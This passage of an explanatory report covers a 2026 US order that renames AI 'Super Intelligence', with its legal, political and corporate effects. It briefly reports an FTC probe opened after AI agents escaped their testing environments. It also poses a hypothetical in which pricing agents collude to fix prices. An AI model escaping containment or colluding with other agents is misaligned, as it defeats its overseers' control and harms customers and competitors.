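By 6 December, Giella found that officials had mostly complied, but that both terms still appeared on the websites of some of the most important agencies. On its page about Pax Silica, an initiative to strengthen the AI supply chain, the State Department calls the initiative its "flagship effort on Super Intelligence" and then uses "AI" four times further down. This looks like an unfinished edit. The order covers websites, so the department presumably should have changed the rest of the page too.

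The Energy Department's problem is harder to fix because it involves proper names. The department announced a set of Genesis Mission awards that would "advance the frontiers of Super Intelligence for science", but six of the 12 Office of Science projects on its list have "AI" in their names. One is AI-extended Interfacial Separations, or AXIS. Its researchers probably chose that name for their application, and if an official changed it to "SI-extended", the acronym would no longer match. Agencies have the same problem when they mention the company Scale AI. The sensible reading of the order is that proper names stay as they are, although the White House does not seem to have said so.

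The new term also appears in documents written for companies. The Justice Department now has a Super Intelligence Task Force, which has published guidance on corporate compliance.

Senior officials were stricter in speech. On 13 November, when a reported telecommunications failure had grounded flights across the country, a reporter asked Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin about the theory that AI was involved. "We call it 'SI' around here, remember," he replied, before saying that he could not rule anything out. Hendrix thought Mullin almost seemed to be joking. The order doesn't tell reporters what to say, so Mullin had no power to correct this one, but his remembering the preferred term during an emergency shows that he had been paying attention to it.

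### California and Congress

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, responded within a day by signing his own executive order on Wednesday 30 September, according to WORLD's *Dueling Trump, Newsom executive orders spar over tech terminology* (2026). Under the order, state agencies will keep using "artificial intelligence", "notwithstanding any rebranded or different terminology used by the federal government".

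Newsom was partly scoring a point against Trump, but his order has practical consequences for anyone who sells software to California. In March he had ordered the state to explore stronger standards for its AI purchases, including privacy and security requirements for suppliers. *As Trump rolls back protections, Governor Newsom signs first-of-its-kind executive order* (2026), published by the governor's office, describes those suppliers as "artificial intelligence companies". A firm whose assistant helps officials answer questions about benefits might therefore bid to supply the same program as "SI" under a federal contract and as "artificial intelligence" under a Californian one.

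Congress doesn't have to follow the order either. On 1 December Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, guaranteed on X that Congress would not use "SI" for artificial intelligence from 2027, Giella reports. He made an exception for a frontier language model that is close to "the high bar of super intelligence" or has reached it, which is roughly the older sense of the phrase.

Lieu can't guarantee this, since no single member controls the wording of bills, but he has some influence as the new chair of the House Democratic caucus. He was also trying to pass his own bill before the end of the year to create powers to shut down frontier AI. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) calls it an "AI Kill Switch" bill.

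Habit is probably a better reason to believe him. Existing federal laws use the term "artificial intelligence", and someone drafting a new bill will want it to fit with them. The day after Trump's UN speech, Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reported on a plan from Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders to ban superintelligence in the older sense and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. They needed "superintelligence" for the systems they wanted to ban and "artificial intelligence" for the whole field. If Congress also made "Super Intelligence" a legal name for the field, federal law would contain two nearly identical terms with very different meanings.

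### The definition due on 28 November

Kratsios had until 28 November to propose legal wording to define Super Intelligence. No proposal seems to have become public by 6 December. He may have missed the deadline or submitted a proposal that the White House has not released. In *AI by any other name?*, Dickey describes a duty to submit the wording but doesn't mention a duty to publish it, so the lack of a public proposal eight days after the deadline is weak evidence that Kratsios missed it.

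On 6 December, Giella still explained Super Intelligence using the order's original definition. If a proposal from Kratsios reaches Congress, Lieu would presumably oppose any definition that covered spam filters.

### Choosing between the two terms

The Chinese technology site 快科技, in *继马斯克后！英伟达、微软等响应特朗普为AI改名的倡议 公开支持超级智能* (2026), said the companies had to balance the government's preference against the industry's usual terms. The government's preference applies to speeches, posts on X and product names, which the president is most likely to notice. Customers and regulators depend on contracts, policies and filings, most of which still say "AI".

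Dickey, a lawyer who advises companies on privacy and AI, says the old term will remain in statutes, state laws, contracts, internal policies, governance frameworks and the questionnaires customers send suppliers. She thinks companies need a way to keep track of both terms, rather than asking whether to change every "AI" to "SI". The two terms could cover the same systems in one document and different systems in another.

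A hospital, for example, might ask a supplier whether its scheduling software uses AI. The supplier has to answer yes, even if its brochures now mention only SI. Or the hospital's contract might forbid the supplier to use patient records "to train AI". A supplier that wrote "SI" in its own data policy would have a poor argument that the ban didn't apply. But it could still have to pay lawyers to settle a dispute that using the same word in both documents would have avoided.

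Defining the term in a sentence would prevent most of these disputes. A company could write that "SI" means artificial intelligence as federal law defines it, but that definition might change if Congress acted on a proposal from Kratsios. The federal definition also refers to objectives that people have set, whereas the one California adopted in 2024 covers systems with "explicit or implicit objectives". A company subject to both definitions would do better to keep "artificial intelligence" in its contracts, copy out the relevant definition in full, and use "Super Intelligence" only in federal paperwork that asks for it.

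## Whether the new name changed how Washington treated the companies

Critics thought companies said "Super Intelligence" to stay on good terms with Trump. By early December, there was little sign that companies using the name had fared better in Washington that autumn than companies that kept saying "AI". Nvidia used the name, yet new export limits still affected its customers and senators still questioned its chief executive. However, only a handful of companies can be compared, and almost every federal decision about them had some other likely cause.

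### The loyalty-test argument

Siegler made the fullest case that the name was a loyalty test. He argued that Trump rewards companies whose leaders flatter him and punishes those whose leaders don't. In his view, saying "Super Intelligence" has almost no downside and refusing is risky, so a prudent chief executive uses the name, preferably where Trump will notice, such as in an interview or a product announcement.

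His main evidence is what happened to Apple. Tim Cook had spent years cultivating Trump, but in May 2025 he skipped a presidential trip to the Middle East. Trump said during the trip that he had "a little problem with Tim Cook", and about a week later he threatened a 25% tariff on iPhones made abroad. In August Cook brought a gift with a gold base to the Oval Office and promised to invest another $100 billion in the United States. Trump said the same day that companies building in the country, such as Apple, would be exempt from his planned tariff on chips.

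Trump also acted against Anthropic. In February 2026 he told federal agencies to stop using its products after the company refused to drop its limits on military use. His treatment of Apple and Anthropic gives good grounds for thinking that he punishes companies that cross him. But both disputes were about much more than vocabulary. Trump wanted Apple to make its phones in America, and Anthropic had turned down the Pentagon. Cook also needed a $100 billion promise to repair the relationship, so it is doubtful that a chief executive could gain much just by using the name "Super Intelligence".

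Siegler also points to Jeff Bezos, who told Fox News "I do like SI", and to Musk, who praised the name shortly before Trump gave him a national science medal. The medal is weak evidence that the praise helped Musk, because the government would normally choose the winners well before the ceremony.

Heer argues that because nothing requires anyone to use the new name, the only reason to use it is to appease the administration. This doesn't follow, since no law required Salesforce to call its product AIForce either, and the company had commercial reasons for choosing that name.

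Using the name is also a poor test of loyalty, because an executive who dislikes Trump can say "Super Intelligence" as easily as an admirer can. A public refusal would reveal more and might identify opponents, since few executives would refuse without a strong reason. Alphabet and Amazon kept "AI" in their October results, and no penalty seems to have followed.

### Other reasons to use the name

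Some companies may have thought the name would help them sell their products. Siegler thinks the industry's talking points have gradually poisoned the "AI" brand, which would give any seller of the technology a reason to want a new one. But Salesforce left SIForce out of its ChatGPTforce announcement in December, which it presumably wouldn't have done if it valued the name for marketing.

Prior use of the term is a good explanation for why Meta adopted the name, since it had been promising "personal superintelligence" since 2025. It partly explains Microsoft's choice, but not those of SpaceX and Salesforce, which had both put "AI" in new names shortly before Trump's order.

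Executives might also have agreed with the policy that came with the name, since Trump opposed international control of AI and let the companies check themselves under the accord. Using the government's name for its own policy could then be simple courtesy. But executives could support the policy without using the name. After the White House lunch, Anthropic's Dario Amodei said that by working with the president "we can win safely", according to Gulf News' *Trump unveils ‘Super Intelligence Force’ as US races ahead in AI*, yet there is no clear evidence that Anthropic has adopted the name.

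Executives used the name mostly in posts and at events that Trump might notice, which somewhat supports the loyalty explanation. SpaceX, however, wrote "SI" in a quarterly report that Trump is unlikely to have read. Courtesy and fear would produce much the same pattern, so it doesn't show which one motivated the executives.

Trump's officials did not always use the new name. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, told reporters after the lunch that leading "in AI" was the most important thing for national security. Five days later, Trump put him in charge of the Super Intelligence Force.

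### The "Gulf of America" precedent

In January 2025, Trump had similarly ordered the Interior Department to rename the Gulf of Mexico the Gulf of America. That order also bound only the federal government, but Google changed its maps on 10 February, and Apple and Microsoft soon did the same. Google showed "Gulf of America" to users in the United States, "Gulf of Mexico" to users in Mexico, and both names to everyone else.

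Google said it was following its usual practice of taking American place names from a federal database, the Geographic Names Information System. This let it change "Gulf of Mexico" to "Gulf of America" on its maps without giving an opinion of the name. Mexico objected anyway, and its president announced in May 2025 that the country had sued Google.

The Associated Press (AP), a news agency with customers around the world, kept using "Gulf of Mexico" while mentioning the new name Trump had chosen. On 11 February the White House barred an AP reporter from an Oval Office event, and officials said the agency's choice of name was the reason. The AP sued. In April a federal judge ordered the White House to restore the AP's access, reasoning that officials who admit some journalists can't exclude others because of their views. In June an appeals court put much of that order on hold, so the White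 House could again exclude the AP from the Oval Office and Air Force One while the case continued.

This is probably the best evidence for the loyalty-test argument, because the White House punished an organisation for refusing to use a name. Any executive who remembered the episode had reason to take Trump's "enemy" post more seriously than an ordinary insult.

The comparison is limited because White House staff can turn a reporter away in an afternoon, while cancelling a contract or refusing an export licence normally involves procedures and written reasons that a company can challenge. Also, no official has publicly linked a decision about a technology company to the company's term for AI.

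Technology companies also had a weaker excuse than the map makers. There is no federal database of product vocabulary that software companies customarily follow, so Benioff couldn't say he was applying a long-standing rule.

The AP seems to have handled the new name for AI much as it handled the renaming of the Gulf of Mexico. In its 4 October story, which Fortune published as *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), the agency wrote "artificial intelligence" and explained that Trump "has tried to rebrand AI".

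### When pressure becomes unlawful

The First Amendment bars the government from punishing people for expressing an opinion or forcing them to express one. On the second ground, the Supreme Court ruled in *West Virginia v. Barnette* in 1943 that schools could not make children salute the flag. Officials may still argue, complain and insult. It is harder to tell persuasion from coercion when an official with power over a company presses it to change what it says without ordering it to.

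The leading recent case is *NRA v. Vullo* (2024). Maria Vullo ran the New York agency that regulates insurers. The National Rifle Association (NRA), a gun-rights group, alleged that in 2018 she met executives of the insurance market Lloyd's and offered to go easy on unrelated violations if Lloyd's stopped doing business with gun groups. The Supreme Court held unanimously that, if this was true, she had violated the First Amendment. An official can't threaten a private party with government action in order to punish or suppress speech the official dislikes.

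The Court looked at the whole context to tell persuasion from coercion. It discussed four factors that lower courts consider, none of which settles a case by itself: the official's words and tone, the official's power over the listener, whether the listener took the words as a threat, and whether the official mentioned bad consequences for refusing.

Trump's post of 8 October was hostile in tone, using capital letters to call people who say "Artificial Intelligence" the enemy. He also has enormous power over the companies, because he appoints the people who run the agencies that license chip exports, buy software and investigate deceptive advertising. It is unclear whether anyone took the post as a threat. Benioff renamed a product the next day but didn't say why, and no company seems to have complained.

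Trump didn't say in the post that "enemies" would lose contracts, face investigations or suffer any other consequence, and this is probably the main weakness in a case against it. Vullo, by contrast, allegedly offered Lloyd's leniency in return for dropping the NRA. Trump also didn't name a company, so a court would probably see the post as harsh but lawful criticism. The AP's experience would strengthen a company's argument that the post implied a threat, but perhaps not enough.

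If a Pentagon official privately told Amazon that its next cloud contract depended on saying "SI" in its advertisements, Amazon would have a strong First Amendment claim. The government can generally choose the words in reports that it pays for, but in 2013 the Supreme Court held that the government couldn't make health charities adopt its position on prostitution as a condition of funding. The same reasoning would make it hard to require a contractor to say "SI" in its own marketing.

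Even a company with a good claim might gain little by suing. After the NRA's case returned to the lower courts, an appeals court held in 2025 that Vullo was immune from damages because the law had not been clear enough in 2018. It can also be difficult to prove that government pressure caused a company's decision. In *Murthy v. Missouri*, decided a month after *Vullo*, the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to federal pressure on social media companies, largely because the companies had their own reasons for removing posts. Salesforce often renames products, so it would have a similar problem showing that Trump's post made it rename this one.

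### What happened to Nvidia

A rule that took effect on 19 November requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Chinese laboratories had been using Nvidia chips in overseas data centres without importing them. The rule makes this harder, so it could reduce demand for Nvidia's products.

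The rule covers a class of chips and doesn't single out Nvidia, and officials probably started work on it well before the naming order, so it would be unreasonable to treat it as a response to anything Huang said in October. Still, neither the name nor the $1 billion pledge protected Nvidia from a costly decision by the same administration.

Huang himself seems to have done better. He resigned in November after reports about his personal conduct, including a relationship with someone suspected of ties to Chinese intelligence. Huang denies that this person is a Chinese asset. Nvidia reinstated him on 23 November, less than two weeks after he resigned. NPR's *Trump claims credit as Jensen Huang returns to Nvidia* (2026) reports that the board said his return posed no national security risk, citing advice from the US government.

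If Trump did help, he did Huang a much bigger favour than any other executive who used the name is known to have received. But Trump had several other reasons to help. Nvidia supplies most of the chips the American industry relies on, and Huang had helped shape the accord and gather signatures for it. Trump had also appointed Huang to the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology in March, months before anyone in government said "Super Intelligence".

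Huang still faced a Senate hearing on 3 December, after his reinstatement. He apologised for falling short of company standards and said he now believed that people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips, according to PBS News' *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, write that members of Congress "laid into" Huang at several hearings that week, and they expect more. The hearings tell us little about the administration, because Congress decides for itself whom to question. According to Newsweek's *Jensen Huang hearing* (2026), a Justice Department official said the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia.

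### What happened to the other companies

The FTC was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, neither of which had clearly adopted the new name. Stan (2026), in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*, reports that the commission's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, opened the investigation after AI agents escaped from their testing environments. The investigation also covered METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models.

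By mid-October the FTC had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). Later that month the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said people at other AI companies had received similar demands, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026).

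The commission's investigation began in the summer, before Trump had chosen the term, and concerned incidents that the companies had disclosed themselves. It therefore didn't begin as a punishment for avoiding the term, though the events of October alone could suggest that. Both companies also signed the accord, which Trump had praised, on 29 September with Ferguson in the room, but this didn't end the investigation.

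No federal contract, approval or penalty for Salesforce, Microsoft or SpaceX after 29 September has a known connection to the name. All three were already selling to the government, so new federal business would not be unusual, even if it came the day after an executive said "Super Intelligence".

| Company | Used the new name? | Federal treatment, October to early December | Likely cause apart from the name |
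|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Yes | Limits on remote access to chips; Trump claimed credit for Huang's return | Policy on China; Nvidia's importance to the industry |
| SpaceX | Yes | National science medal for Musk | Selection probably came earlier |
| Salesforce | Yes | No known contract or penalty linked to the name | Not applicable |
| Microsoft | Yes | No known contract or penalty linked to the name | Not applicable |
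| OpenAI | Unclear | FTC subpoena | Safety incidents disclosed before the order |
| Anthropic | Unclear | FTC subpoena and demands for executives' testimony | Safety incidents disclosed before the order |

### Why the comparison can't settle much

Of the seven large companies whose usage is reasonably clear, four used the name. If Washington had favoured four of the seven at random, the chance of picking exactly those four would be 1 in 35, so a perfect match would at least be suggestive. But the chance of picking three or more of them would be about 37%, so a single exception, such as Nvidia, is enough to make the pattern unconvincing.

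Even if the companies that adopted the name were exactly the ones Washington treated better, the cause would be unclear. The companies that depend most on Washington have the most reason to please Trump and are also the most likely to receive contracts. A defence supplier might say "SI" in October and win a contract in November that it would have won anyway.

Timing also makes the name's effect hard to judge. Investigations, export rules and large contracts take months to prepare, so most of the decisions in October and November probably began in the spring or summer. Any effect on decisions that officials began after the order might not appear until 2027. If the reward was a returned phone call or a softer draft of a rule, outsiders might never learn of it.

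Better evidence would be an official's email tying a decision to a company's vocabulary, a federal tender that gave bidders points for saying "SI", or two similar companies that applied for the same approval at about the same time, only one of which used the name. No such evidence seems to have surfaced by early December. For now, it seems the name had no visible effect on how Washington treated the companies, though a small effect could easily have gone unnoticed.

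### The Super Intelligence Force

Clayton leads the Super Intelligence Force together with Ferguson, the Pentagon's chief technology officer Emil Michael, and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. (Carter also lists Vance and Bessent as members, but the AP doesn't. They may belong to the group without leading it.)

Trump told the Force to coordinate the government's dealings with consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, operators of critical infrastructure and "Super Intelligence Companies". He counted companies such as Google in the last group, whatever they call themselves.

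As Stan points out, the Force has no budget and no statutory authority. It can't fine a company or block a model by itself, but its leaders have considerable powers in their own jobs. Ferguson's commission can demand documents, and Michael oversees the Pentagon's technology research. Companies may therefore find the Force's requests hard to refuse.

The Force held its first official meeting on 15 October and adopted a charter, which started a 120-day period for working out how the government should handle AI. Counted from the meeting, that period ends on 12 February 2027. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the Force asked the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology to evaluate risks in three areas: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure; biosecurity and technology with both civilian and military uses; and control of models and accountability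 for them.

Trump had appointed both Huang and Mark Zuckerberg to the council, so two signers of the accord could help judge the risks of their own industry. Their knowledge would be useful, but their companies have a lot of money at stake in that judgment.

The Force also told AI developers to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to Stan (2026) in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. This was firmer than Trump's tone in September, when he praised the companies for policing themselves. By December the Force had agreed with the companies on deadlines for safety controls and auditors. None of these demands concerns the word the companies use for AI.

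Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the National Security Agency, says in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success* that self-regulation can be effective, but that safety and public trust will also require work with the government and others.

Some members of Congress want more than cooperation. Hashim and colleagues describe three bills that would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's version would require approval before a company could release an advanced model, which Hashim and colleagues say would in effect formalise what the administration already does. If they are right, officials already informally influence releases. Informal decisions leave less of a record, so a company would struggle to prove that a delay had anything to do with the name it used.

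### The Justice Department's task force

The Justice Department has its own Super Intelligence Task Force, separate from the similarly named Force at the White House. Associate Attorney General Stanley Woodward and Associate Deputy Attorney General Stephen Weiss lead it. *Justice Department Launches Super Intelligence Task Force* (J News Network, 2026) quotes Attorney General Todd Blanche saying that the task force will help the department work with Clayton. *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse* (Dille, 2026) describes it as the department's main link to the White House group.

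A third body, the Department of Justice's Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force, still has the old term in its name. The department set it up in January 2026 to challenge state laws on AI. The memo that created it, *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026), quotes Trump as saying that AI companies must be free to innovate "without cumbersome regulation". The administration was therefore already siding with the industry against the states eight months before it had a new name for the technology.

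| Body | Announced | Main job |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force (Justice Department) | 9 January 2026 | Challenge state AI laws |
| Super Intelligence Force (White House) | 4 October 2026 | Coordinate federal AI policy and dealings with companies |
| Super Intelligence Task Force (Justice Department) | 5 November 2026 | Coordinate criminal and civil enforcement involving AI |

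### What prosecutors ask of companies

On 3 December the Department of Justice published a nine-page memo on how prosecutors will judge compliance programmes, the systems companies use to prevent and detect crimes by their own staff. The memo covers companies that "develop, deploy, or use SI", according to the department's announcement (2026).

The memo applies to a very wide group if it uses the naming order's definition, although Compliance Week's *DOJ guidance sets the bar for what prosecutors expect* (2026) describes super intelligence as the department's term for "advanced AI". A regional bank that uses a simple program to screen loan applications would be unwise to assume that the memo applies only to companies like OpenAI.

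*DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the Justice Department's memo creates no new legal duties and doesn't require any particular technology, test or record-keeping method. The department says it won't act as a "general regulator" of AI. Prosecutors will apply existing law and look for evidence that people at a company took part in wrongdoing or deliberately ignored it. A company doesn't become criminally liable merely because its AI did something unplanned.

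Companies should be ready to tell prosecutors what their AI has permission to do, which tools they use to track and reduce risks, and how managers learn of incidents and respond to them. Prosecutors will also consider whether senior leaders understand the risks. In the department's announcement, Weiss added that companies should monitor the effects of their systems in real time and welcome independent testing.

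If a building supplier let an AI agent set its prices and the agent started fixing them with a competitor's agent, prosecutors would want to know who gave the agent that power and whether anyone was watching it. Managers who saw the agents' messages and did nothing could be in serious trouble. If the company's monitoring caught the scheme within days, and the company stopped it and reported itself, prosecutors could count this as strong evidence that the compliance programme worked. Telling the agent to "follow the law" would not be enough by itself.

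The memo also cites the accord when it says companies need rigorous internal controls. The citation may give the accord some influence beyond the six companies whose leaders signed it, since prosecutors could ask any company about similar controls.

Nothing in Smalley's account of the memo requires a company to say "Super Intelligence". The building supplier would face the same questions if it called its agent AI, SI or just pricing software. The basic approach is also older than the name. Prosecutors have had instructions to consider how companies manage AI risks since September 2024, when the department updated its handbook on compliance programmes under President Joe Biden, as Bloomberg Law's *DOJ Gives Prosecutors AI Risk Assessment Rules for Company Talks* (2024) reported.
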